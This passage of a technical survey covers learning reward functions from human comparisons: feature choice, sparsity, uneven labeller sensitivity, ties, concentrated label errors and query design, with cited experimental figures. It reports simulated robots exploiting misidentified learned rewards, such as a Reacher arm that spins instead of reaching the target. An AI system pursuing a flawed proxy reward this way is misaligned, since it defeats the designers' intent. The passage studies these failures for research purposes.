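*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward is easier to identify when it is computed from fewer features. The learner watches two experts instead of asking for comparisons. The experts have the same reward function but work in different environments or discount the future differently. Each expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, the long-run value of being there. In a flat with three rooms and three actions, that makes 6 unknowns for the two experts. A separate reward for every combination of room and action adds 9 more, while a reward computed from two features adds only 2.

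With fewer features there are fewer unknowns, but the experts' behaviour provides the same number of equations, so the equations are more likely to determine all the unknowns. Rolland and colleagues turn this into an exact test on the rank of a matrix. If some weighting of the features gives every state and action the same reward, the test shows whether the reward is identifiable up to an added constant. If no weighting does this, even the constant can be identifiable.

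The same is true of comparisons. If duration and price are the only features, no choice of weights adds the same amount to every trip's reward, so the constant is no longer free. But the constant then comes from the assumption about the features rather than from the passenger's answers, and a wrong assumption would give a wrong constant.

Leaving out a feature that matters causes an error that more data cannot reduce. Suppose the learner records only the duration of each trip, and every taxi in the data charges 0.30 dollars a minute. The learned reward then falls by 0.16 per minute, of which 0.06 is due to the fare, and the model predicts every choice between taxis perfectly. Then a free shuttle opens. It takes 25 minutes, while the taxi takes 20 minutes and costs 6 dollars. The passenger's true reward is 0.7 higher for the shuttle, but the learned reward is 0.8 higher for the taxi.

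Missing features can also create false near ties. Two 20-minute trips that cost 4 and 10 dollars have identical features for this learner, so it predicts an even split, but the passenger would choose the cheaper one 77 per cent of the time. A useful check is to repeat comparisons between options with identical features. If the answers do not split evenly, the reward depends on something the features leave out, or people do not choose as the preference model assumes.

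### Irrelevant and missing features in robot tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known experiments on this trade-off in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained small neural networks on comparisons that a program had labelled from the true reward, then trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. In one task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors. Eight of the network's 13 inputs were irrelevant, including the angles and speeds of the joints. The other tasks were feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch.

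| Task | Comparisons | Correct on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

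The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training data, faster joints went with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on the test pairs, where speeds were moderate. But reinforcement learning could make the arm spin far faster than in any of the data, and at those speeds joint speed affected the learned reward more than distance to the target did. Removing all the irrelevant inputs improved the behaviour drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs left in.

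Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was relevant. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward movement towards the back of the head instead of closeness to the mouth. The problem in both tasks came from features that were correlated in the data but stopped being correlated during training, as the taxi features do on the toll road. This is more likely when a feature is irrelevant, but it can also happen with relevant features. Each result is an average over only three training runs, but the differences in Reacher and itch scratching are very large.

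Tien and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out relevant features. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward model had all the relevant features. When they hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0 per cent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. A robot trained on the true reward without seeing the food still succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, so the task could be learned without that information, but the reward could not be recovered.

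Adding a useful feature can improve performance more than removing irrelevant ones. In the scratching task, using more data, enlarging the network, and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input recording whether the robot had just made a successful scratch, even though the network could in principle have computed this from the positions and forces it already received.

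*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also finds that ordinary comparisons do little to separate correlated features. In its experiments on simulated robot tasks, the number of comparisons per task was increased from 200 to 2,000. Standard methods improved only slightly before levelling off, because the extra pairs contained the same misleading correlations. A method that also used stated reasons for the choices continued to improve, and it still worked well when 75 per cent of the reasons were missing. A reason such as "it was closer to the target" indicates which of the correlated features mattered, which the choice alone does not.

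### Using only a few of the dimensions

People may care about only a few of the features that a designer records. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study the case in which at most k of the d feature weights are nonzero, but the learner does not know which. They prove that the best achievable squared error from n comparisons, averaged over the compared pairs, is of order k·ln(d/k)/n instead of d/n. The logarithm appears because the learner must find out which features matter. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k·ln(d/k) is about 46, so the learner needs roughly 20 times fewer comparisons if the constants are similar.

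The method that reaches this rate fits a separate model for every possible set of k features. With 1,000 features, there are about 3 × 10²³ sets of 10, which is too many to fit. The practical alternative is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for the penalized method. The table compares them with the other rates for 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, leaving out all constants.

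| Method | Order of the squared error | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum likelihood | d/n | 0.1 |
| Search over all sets of k features | k·ln(d/k)/n | 0.005 |
| Penalty, no condition on the correlations | √(k·ln(d)/n) | 0.083 |
| Penalty, with a condition on the eigenvalues of Σ | k·ln(d)/n | 0.007 |

Without the extra condition, the penalty's guarantee is hardly better than that of ordinary maximum likelihood. The condition is likely to fail when features are strongly correlated, which is also when the penalty would be most useful. If duration and price almost always rise together, the penalty may put all the weight on the wrong one. This would barely change the error Yao and colleagues measure, because they also average over the compared pairs, but it would matter on the toll road.

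Their lower bound depends on the rank of Σ (the number of independent directions in the compared differences) rather than on the number of features, d. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, so a language model with thousands of features may need fewer comparisons than d suggests. But directions outside the span of the compared differences don't raise the bound, because the error measure ignores them. If training moves the model's responses in one of those directions, the comparisons give no information about how the reward changes.

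Another approach restricts the parameters of a neural network instead of the features of the states. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) uses reward networks with several thousand parameters but lets the answers change them in only 200 directions. To find these directions, the method first trains the network briefly on 8 labelled pairs and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. A standard matrix decomposition then extracts the main directions in which the snapshots vary. After that, an extended Kalman filter, a method commonly used to track moving objects, keeps a best estimate and an uncertainty for each direction and updates both after every answer.

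Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 further comparisons each. A program gave the answers, and roughly 5 to 15 per cent of them were wrong. The method took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 and 780 minutes for two traditional ways of tracking uncertainty, and was about five times as fast as training five separate networks. In one set of runs, it gave new answers a probability of about 80 per cent (as a geometric mean), compared with 60 per cent for the five networks. When both methods used 100 networks, the figures were closer, at 77 and 73 per cent.

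Sixty yes-or-no answers cannot determine 200 numbers, because each answer narrows the uncertainty in only one direction, leaving at least 140 directions as uncertain as they were at the start. Much of the method's success must therefore come from its starting assumptions, including the choice of the 200 directions. However, random directions worked about as well or better once there were enough of them. Choosing the most informative questions contributed little, as the improvement over random questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

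The better predictions did not lead to better behaviour either, as policies trained on the rewards from all the methods performed about equally well, and close to those trained on the true reward. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated answers with answers from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the new answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreements between the workers.

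## How people err when two options are close

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people are equally sensitive to reward differences in every pair. In practice, some differences are easier to notice than others, so an even split of answers has two possible explanations. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference between them is hidden. Two clear and correct recipes for the same soup are close in value, so picking the worse one does little harm. If one of two fluent medical answers recommends a dangerous dose in its fourth paragraph, the answers are far apart in value, but readers who miss the dose will split almost evenly between them, even though picking the wrong one could kill someone.

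### Sensitivity that varies between pairs

In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing option A over option B are

η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the reward gap as the person would judge it after considering everything relevant. The choice sensitivity β is never negative but can differ from pair to pair. The default η is a tendency to choose A regardless of its reward, for example because it comes first or looks tidier. Because the noise now varies, we measure reward gaps in a fixed unit, the noise in a comparison with β = 1.

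Three very different situations can produce the same answers:

| Situation | Δ | β | η | Log odds | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and people pay attention | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A is worse, but looks tidier | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information about their options only while it is worth the effort. In that theory, β is the inverse of the cost of information. The theory yields the formula only for choices made under one particular state of the evidence, but Xing assumes that the formula also describes ordinary labels, which average over many such states. The paper, a single-author preprint, therefore works out what would follow if people chose this way but does not prove that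 they do.

### What the labels leave open

With unlimited answers about a pair, a learner can determine its log odds, but these are the same in all three rows. If the learner can rule out defaults, it can conclude that A is better when more than half of the answers favor A, because β cannot be negative. It cannot determine the size of the gap from any number of answers, because people's choices depend only on the product βΔ.

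Even a learner that knows β needs many answers when β is low. A majority vote is right 95 per cent of the time after about 10.8/(βΔ)² answers, so the large gap in the second row takes 1,080 answers, as many as the near tie between the kitchen and the hall. Xing proves that any method needs at least 4(1 − 2α)²/(βΔ)² answers to find the better option with an error rate of at most α, which is 324 answers for the same gap at a 5 per cent error rate. As in Chen and Tan's lower bound, the method has to tell a gap of Δ from one of −Δ, and at β = 0 both give the same distribution of answers.

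One answer gives β²p(1 − p) of information about the reward gap Δ, where β is people's sensitivity to the gap and p is the probability of choosing A. When the options are close, doubling sensitivity, perhaps by highlighting the doses in the two medical answers, therefore gives as much information as collecting four times as many labels. Sensitivity also affects which pairs are worth asking about. A learner that selects evenly split pairs because p(1 − p) is highest there may end up with pairs whose differences people barely notice. If β = 0.05 for such a pair, an answer gives 1/400 as much information about Δ as it would for an equally split pair with β = 1.

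### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven sensitivity can also make the learner rank two options wrongly even when most people choose correctly in every pair. Suppose that A, B and C are answers to the same question, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. C is identical to B except for an obvious mistake, so people easily see that B is better. A takes a different approach, which makes it harder to compare with the others. The log odds in the table have the same proportions as those in an example by Xing.

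| Pair | Δ | β | Log odds | People who choose the better answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

If the learner collects the same number of answers about each pair and fits the usual Bradley–Terry model, the scores approach 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The learner therefore ranks B above A, and more answers only increase its confidence in that ranking.

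The direct comparison favours A over B by 0.4 in log odds. The indirect comparison through C favours B over A by 1.6, because B beats C by 2 and A beats C by only 0.4. A model with one score per answer cannot fit both results, and here the indirect evidence outweighs the direct evidence, so the model ranks B above A. The ranking also depends on which questions the learner asks. With 1.5 times as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, the model would rank A first.

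Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for A over C should be 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, but they are 0.4. The learner can therefore detect that the answers don't fit the model, but it can't determine from them which of the three pairs has an unusual sensitivity.

### Measuring sensitivity directly

Measuring β requires a task in which the experimenter already knows the gap between the options. Xing reanalysed a 2017 experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the bars 0 to 3 quality levels apart and recorded choices, response times and eye movements.

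Across all participants, each extra level of quality raised the log odds of choosing the better bar by 1.14. Individual participants' figures ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold difference. Some of this variation may reflect eyesight or effort, since β covers everything that affects how strongly a person responds to the gap.

A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time contained 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, which is why some methods for learning rewards also record response times. However, a large difference that is hard to see could also slow people down. The experimenters varied only how close the bars were in quality, so the experiment does not show that response times can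 distinguish such a difference from a small one.

Gaze had an effect somewhat like that of the default η. For a given difference in quality, looking at one bar for a second longer than at the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as an extra level of quality. Looking longer may not cause the choice, because people may look longer at the option they already favour. Judging angles may also differ from judging which behaviour one prefers.

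### Cyclic preferences in votes on chatbots

In the example with three answers, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Any set of scores would make this sum zero. Preferences for which such a sum is not zero have a *cyclic component*, which no reward function can reproduce. The majorities need not form a cycle, and in the example most people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The size of the component is the share of the squared log odds left over after fitting scores by least squares, which is 31 per cent in the example.

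Xing looked for a cyclic component in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The dataset contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic component was 4.2 per cent. In 2,000 simulated datasets in which one score per model was exactly right, the component averaged 2.5 per cent by chance, and was rarely at least as large as in the real data (p = 0.008).

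The result suggests that no single set of scores fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote, much of it due to sampling noise. The evidence also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a vote for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was not significant when Xing included pairs with fewer votes.

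Varying attention is only one possible cause, because each vote comes from a different visitor with a different prompt. Suppose that half the visitors have a sensitivity of 0.45 and the other half 2.7, the extremes in the experiment with the bars, and that each visitor follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. On average, they choose the better option 77 per cent of the time at a gap of 1 and 85 per cent of the time at a gap of 2. The corresponding log odds are 1.23 and 1.76, but under a single Bradley–Terry model the second would be twice the first. Pooling the votes therefore creates a cyclic component even though no visitor's own preferences contain one.

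### When similarity makes a choice easier

Similar options are the hardest to compare only if their rewards are also close. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that for a given difference in value, similar options are easier to compare because people have fewer advantages and disadvantages to weigh. In one of their examples, a phone plan costs 10.95 dollars a month plus 4.45 dollars per gigabyte. A plan at 11 dollars plus 3.45 per gigabyte is obviously better for most people, but judging a plan at 32 dollars plus 1.60 per gigabyte takes some calculation. For someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, both alternatives save the same 11.30 dollars.

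The experiments covered choices between goods with several attributes, lotteries and delayed payments. People who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. The options' closeness in value could not fully explain this difference.

Models of this kind treat the difficulty of a comparison as a distance. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that if A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then A cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare with C. The example with three answers breaks this rule. If difficulty is 1/β, it is 2.5 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 5 for A and C, which is more than the other two combined. The ranking can be wrong even when the rule holds. If 66 per cent of people, rather than 60 per cent, chose A over C, the difficulty of that pair would be 3, which the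 rule allows, but B's fitted score would still be slightly higher than A's.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the effect of similarity on 1.8 million Arena votes. Leaving out ties, they estimated that sensitivity was 1.37 times as high for two versions of the same language model as for unrelated models, 1.26 times as high for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 times as high for other models from the same laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller dataset from 2025.

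Shared errors could explain this. If people's impressions of two options are wrong in the same direction, the errors partly cancel when people compare the options. With normally distributed errors, a correlation of ρ between them raises the sensitivity by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). A factor of 1.37 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 if the errors for unrelated models are independent.

The finding counts against the simplest version of the attention account, in which people choose less decisively between options that are hard to tell apart. However, voters declared a tie in 44 per cent of comparisons between versions of the same model, compared with 35 per cent for unrelated models. Some voters may have missed the differences and chosen "tie" instead of guessing. Counting each tie as half a vote reduces the factor from 1.37 to 1.19, which is still above 1.

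Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that differences between voters could also produce the pattern. It may also not carry over to reward models, because they compare answers to one prompt instead of averaging over many. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, sensitivity was 1.17 times as high for pairs written by the same model as for other pairs, but this did not hold in the training part of the data alone.

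### Where the errors fall

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites studies in which human labellers disagreed about 25 per cent of the time. It also cites realistic error rates between 5 and 38 per cent. It is hard to tell from such figures which comparisons people get wrong. If every pair had a reward gap of 1.76, two people would disagree on 25 per cent of pairs, and each would choose the worse option 15 per cent of the time. They would also disagree on 25 per cent of pairs if half the pairs were exact ties and everyone agreed on the rest.

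Near ties alone cannot explain some errors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the environment's reward in 60 and 55 per cent of comparisons in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The paper describes the labels as exceptionally noisy, but guessing would be wrong only half the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, the labellers probably judged the clips by something other than the programmed reward.

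Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it matters where errors fall. A program compared pairs of clips by their true reward, and the researchers then reversed 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of its answers. They chose which answers to reverse in several ways:

- *Uniform noise* affects all pairs equally.
- *Similarity noise* mostly affects pairs in which the robot goes through similar states and actions. Li and colleagues measured similarity either from the raw numbers or from a compressed representation that a neural network had learned.
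- *Magnitude noise* depends on how much the clips differ in a chosen feature, such as the force of the motors.
- *Margin noise* reverses every answer for the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, as predicted by the reward model during training.
- *Hybrid noise* combines margin noise with one of the other kinds.

They used these labels to train simulated robots with RIME, a method designed to find and correct wrong labels. The table gives the average final return (total true reward per episode) on three walking and running tasks when 30 per cent of labels were wrong.

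| Type of error | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similarity, from raw numbers | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similarity and margin combined | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Concentrated errors did more harm than uniform errors on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but not on Walker. Each result is an average of only five runs, with standard deviations of roughly 80 to 230, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. When five other error types or variants are included, one of them designed to deceive RIME, concentrated errors led to a lower return than uniform errors in 83 per cent of comparisons at an error rate of 10 per cent, 46 per cent at a rate of 20, 75 per cent at 30 and 67 per cent at 40. On three robot-arm tasks, margin noise was usually more harmful than uniform noise, while magnitude noise was often less harmful.

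### Why a filter misses concentrated errors

RIME keeps labels that agree with the reward model's predictions and flips those to which the model assigns a very low probability. This works for wrong labels on clear comparisons. At a predicted gap of 3, the correct label adds 0.05 to the loss and the wrong one adds 3.05. At a predicted gap of 0.1, the figures are 0.64 and 0.74, so no threshold can reliably separate wrong labels from correct ones.

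The reward model can also learn the errors. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about four to one in any large group of similar pairs. A model that follows the majority then predicts the correct answer, and the wrong labels disagree with its predictions. If all the errors instead fall on one fifth of the pairs, every label in that group is wrong. The model may learn the reverse of the true preference there, and the filter may treat any correct labels it later receives for similar pairs as mistakes.

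Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three methods without a filter for wrong labels. By their count, RIME did not come first in 94 per cent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 per cent on Walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped. For comparison, if all four methods were equally good, each would not come first in 75 per cent of cases. The average final returns in their tables give lower figures for RIME of 81, 50 and 28 per cent.

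The filter therefore seems to have hurt performance on HalfCheetah but helped on Quadruped. The worst failure was on HalfCheetah, with 40 per cent of labels wrong and similarity and margin noise combined. RIME's average return there was almost zero, compared with 280 for PEBBLE and 240 for RUNE.

Margin noise is probably more severe than the errors people make on near ties, because it reverses every answer in the affected group, while someone who cannot tell two clips apart still picks the better one about half the time. The predicted gap can also be small when the true gap is large, especially early in training, so some of the reversed answers are more like missing a hidden difference than misjudging a near tie.

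Errors on pairs that really are close can do little harm. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to compare images of a pole balanced on a cart. It gave the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time, mostly when the pole leaned at nearly the same angle in both images. A policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels with the same share of errors spread evenly across pairs. Larger versions of the model made fewer errors, but their labels did not have this advantage over labels with evenly spread errors, though Li and colleagues ran those experiments only once.

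The vision-language models did much worse when a robot arm had to push a football into a goal. Between 30 and 46 per cent of their labels were wrong, and none of the policies trained on those labels solved the task. In one image, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and chose the other image. Collecting more labels for the same images would probably repeat this mistake, but adding a second camera angle might prevent it.

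## Ways to learn more from close comparisons

Showing labellers a second camera angle helps when they miss a difference between two options. When labellers see both options clearly and still find them almost equal, researchers can ask for a more detailed answer, choose pairs that make the difference more obvious, or teach labellers to judge differently. Some researchers discard the close pairs instead.

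### Letting people answer "equal"

The simplest addition is a third answer, "equal". The learner then needs a preference model with three outcomes, such as the one the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. People form a noisy impression of the reward gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but answer "equal" when the impression is smaller than a threshold τ. This gives

P(A) = σ(Δ − τ), P(B) = σ(−Δ − τ), P(equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

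The learner fits τ along with the rewards, and each "equal" answer adds ln P(equal) to the log likelihood.

Suppose people say "equal" a third of the time when two options have the same reward, which makes the threshold τ about 0.69. They then choose the kitchen over the hall 35.6 per cent of the time, choose the hall 31.1 per cent of the time, and say "equal" 33.3 per cent of the time. That is almost exactly as often as if the gap were zero, so the learner can infer very little about a gap this small from the number of ties. Allowing ties still helps because it removes the votes that people would have cast on the weakest impressions. The majority of the remaining votes is right 95 per cent of the time after about 910 questions, instead of 1,080 with a forced choice, and no other threshold reduces the number further. If people said "equal" 80 per cent of the time, the learner would need about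 1,670 questions.

Many learners have no three-way model and either drop the ties or count each as half a vote for both sides. Neither habit changes which option is ahead, but both distort the fitted gap:

| True gap | Fitted gap, ties dropped | Fitted gap, ties as half votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 4.78 |

Dropping ties increases the small gap by a third but the large one by only 14 per cent, so multiplying all gaps by the same factor can't correct the result. For small gaps, if t is the share of ties, dropping them multiplies the gap by 1 + t, while counting each as half a vote for each side multiplies it by 1 − t². Bakshi and colleagues gave two figures for the extra sensitivity between versions of the same language model, 1.37 with ties dropped and 1.19 with half votes. Ties made up 44 per cent of comparisons between such versions and 35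 per cent of those between unrelated models. Correcting for these shares brings both figures to about 1.29.

Dropping ties is most harmful when everyone calls a pair equal, because it removes the pair from the data entirely. If people compared the kitchen only with the hall and always called them equal, no comparisons involving the kitchen remain, and its reward can't be identified. Keeping the "equal" answers would place its reward close to the hall's.

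A learner can also go wrong by treating "equal" as exactly equal. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method for errorless answers that requires the two rewards in each tie to be exactly the same. Suppose three states have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and a person calls two states equal when their rewards differ by less than 0.5. The person then calls the first and second states equal, and the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. No reward function satisfies all three requirements. Requiring only that tied rewards lie within some distance of each other would avoid the contradiction.

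### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (December 2025) uses signals of how strong each preference was, such as response time or the share of annotators who agreed, so annotators don't have to answer an extra question. Because some people respond faster than others, the method can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, from strongest preference to weakest, and it uses only the order.

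Suppose an annotator quickly chose the study over the hall and slowly chose the kitchen over the hall. If the model's gaps for these choices are s₁ and s₂, the ranking has the probability

e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator comes from an artificial last entry with a gap of 0, which makes negative gaps unlikely. With only one comparison in the ranking, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

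Ranking pairs by preference strength helps because training then widens large reward gaps more, and small ones less, than it would with separate Bradley–Terry terms. This holds even when each pair has only one label. For gaps of 1 and 0.1, the slopes of the log probability with respect to each gap are 0.27 and 0.475 with two separate Bradley–Terry terms, and 0.44 and 0.25 with the ranking.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed only 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match the Bradley–Terry model. Shuffling the response times made it clearly worse, so the times contributed. The results on real labels were mixed. MultiPref is a dataset of comparisons between language-model responses in which four annotators judged every pair. Ranking pairs by the annotators' agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points, and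 the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. The saving is in pairs, not labels, because measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair. Using annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.414).

Response time was a poor measure of preference strength on MultiPref. The annotators also had to rate strength, judge separate qualities and write justifications, which probably obscured the time they spent choosing. Response time would also be misleading if people were slow because a large difference was hard to find, as with the dangerous dose. Ranking that comparison as the weakest preference would teach the model that the dose hardly matters.

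Knowing that a preference is weak also doesn't show which option is better. Preference strength can show this only through comparisons with a third option. If people prefer A strongly to C and slightly to B, then B is better than C. For the kitchen and the hall, the learner would have to detect that people prefer the study to the hall slightly more strongly than they prefer it to the kitchen. The study's reward is 1.0 above the hall's and 0.9 above the kitchen's, so the difference to detect is still 0.1.

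### Asking which pair is easier

*Comparing Comparisons* (2024) describes *distinguishability queries*, in which a person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to compare, and then gives a preference for that pair only. The aim is to learn the strength of preferences without making people judge the hard comparisons. The paper reports promising results on standard benchmarks, using queries chosen to be both easy to answer and informative.

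A simple likelihood for such an answer multiplies two probabilities. The first is the probability of calling pair 1 easier, σ(k(|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|)), where k is how sharply people sense differences in difficulty. The second is the usual Bradley–Terry probability of the preference that follows.

If the two pairs are "study or hall" and "kitchen or hall", people will usually find the first easier and answer that one. This gives the learner evidence that the kitchen and the hall are close, but it rarely learns which is better. To find out, it can offer "study or hall" and "study or kitchen". The study is better than both the hall and the kitchen, so the pair containing the worse of those two is easier. But the two pairs are almost equally difficult, so with k = 1 people pick "study or hall" as easier only 52.5 per cent of the time, exactly as often as they would choose the kitchen over the hall. Asking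 which pair is easier is more informative than asking about the kitchen and the hall directly only if people sense difficulty more sharply than reward.

The likelihood also assumes that difficulty depends only on the reward gap, which Shubatt and Yang's phone plans contradict.

### Choosing pairs that differ in few features

Another approach still asks which of two options a person prefers, but changes how the options are chosen. In EARS, a method by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, two language models play a stakeholder and a facilitator and propose a short list of reward features for a task. EARS then creates hypothetical outcomes by choosing values for those features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. From many candidate pairs that differ in at most two features, it selects the pair on which its current reward models' predictions differ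 most. It uses the person's answer in the Bradley–Terry likelihood as usual.

Such a pair presents the labeller with one plain trade-off and leaves little room for a hidden difference. The designer can also make the difference in each feature large, so that even a small weight produces a large reward gap, as with the taxi ride that is 50 minutes shorter. But the invented outcomes may be impossible, and people may not judge them sensibly.

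Limiting each pair to differences in two features reduces the information each comparison gives. Suppose a task has ten features and all reward gaps are small. A pair that differs by one unit in every feature gives information about ten weights, while a pair that differs by one unit in two features gives a fifth as much information in total. To make up for this, people would have to be √5, or about 2.2, times as sensitive to the reward gap in the simpler pairs. People may be that much more sensitive, but the labels in the experiments came from a simulated teacher or the language model Gemini 3, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill fixed the limit of two features in advance because they expected it to help labellers.

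The experiments do show that a short feature list helps. With 2,000 noisy simulated labels, the rank correlations between the learned and true orderings of real trajectories were 0.73 and 0.94 for two pandemic rewards. When EARS built its pairs from the simulator's raw variables instead, the correlations were −0.42 and −0.05.

### Designing the environment

In many environments, every available behaviour has nearly the same reward. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, change the environment to bring the differences out. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights and builds each question in the following steps:

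1. Propose an environment, for example new terrain types for the streets in a delivery task.
2. Draw several very different sets of weights from the current distribution.
3. Compute the best trajectory in that environment for each set.
4. Find the pair of trajectories whose comparison would reduce the uncertainty about the weights most.
5. Repeat with other environments, and show the person the best pair found.

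The person just picks a trajectory, and the learner updates the distribution with Bayes' rule and the Bradley–Terry probability.

Expected information gain, the measure in the fourth step, steers the method away from near ties. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, one with a gap of 0.1 in favour of A and the other with the same gap in favour of B. An answer gives only 0.0018 bits about which function is right. If another environment widens both gaps to 2, an answer gives 0.47 bits, about 260 times as much. As with longer clips, a new environment can enlarge a small difference only if the difference recurs, as a difference between terrains does along a route.

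In a study with 25 participants, each person answered six questions per task for each method. With CRED, the median correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.97 for moving a cup across a cluttered table and 0.78 for the delivery task. A method that compared random trajectories in random environments reached 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's pairs easier to compare, with a median of 6 on a seven-point scale against 4.5. The search over environments and trajectories takes a lot of computation.

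These correlations are a poor measure of how well a learner recovers small reward differences. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, and the true weights on the table were −2 for passing over electronics, −1 for length, and −0.1 each for passing over fruit and accessories. If the four features varied equally and independently, a learner that got the signs of both small weights wrong would still reach a correlation of 0.99.

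### Changing how people judge

Whether two clips are nearly tied also depends on how people judge them. If the robot stays permanently in the room where each clip ends, a labeller who adds up rewards will consider "study then hall" and "hall then study" tied, but one who judges the robot's decisions will not.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people from one way of judging to another without changing what they value. Participants learned the rewards of a small driving game, such as 50 points for reaching the goal and −1 for most moves, and then compared short routes. The researchers tested three interventions:

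- *Showing the numbers.* The screen displayed each route's partial return or regret, computed from the true reward. This is impossible in practice, where nobody knows the true reward.
- *Training.* Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it, with feedback.
- *Rewording the question.* Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" or "reflects better decision-making".

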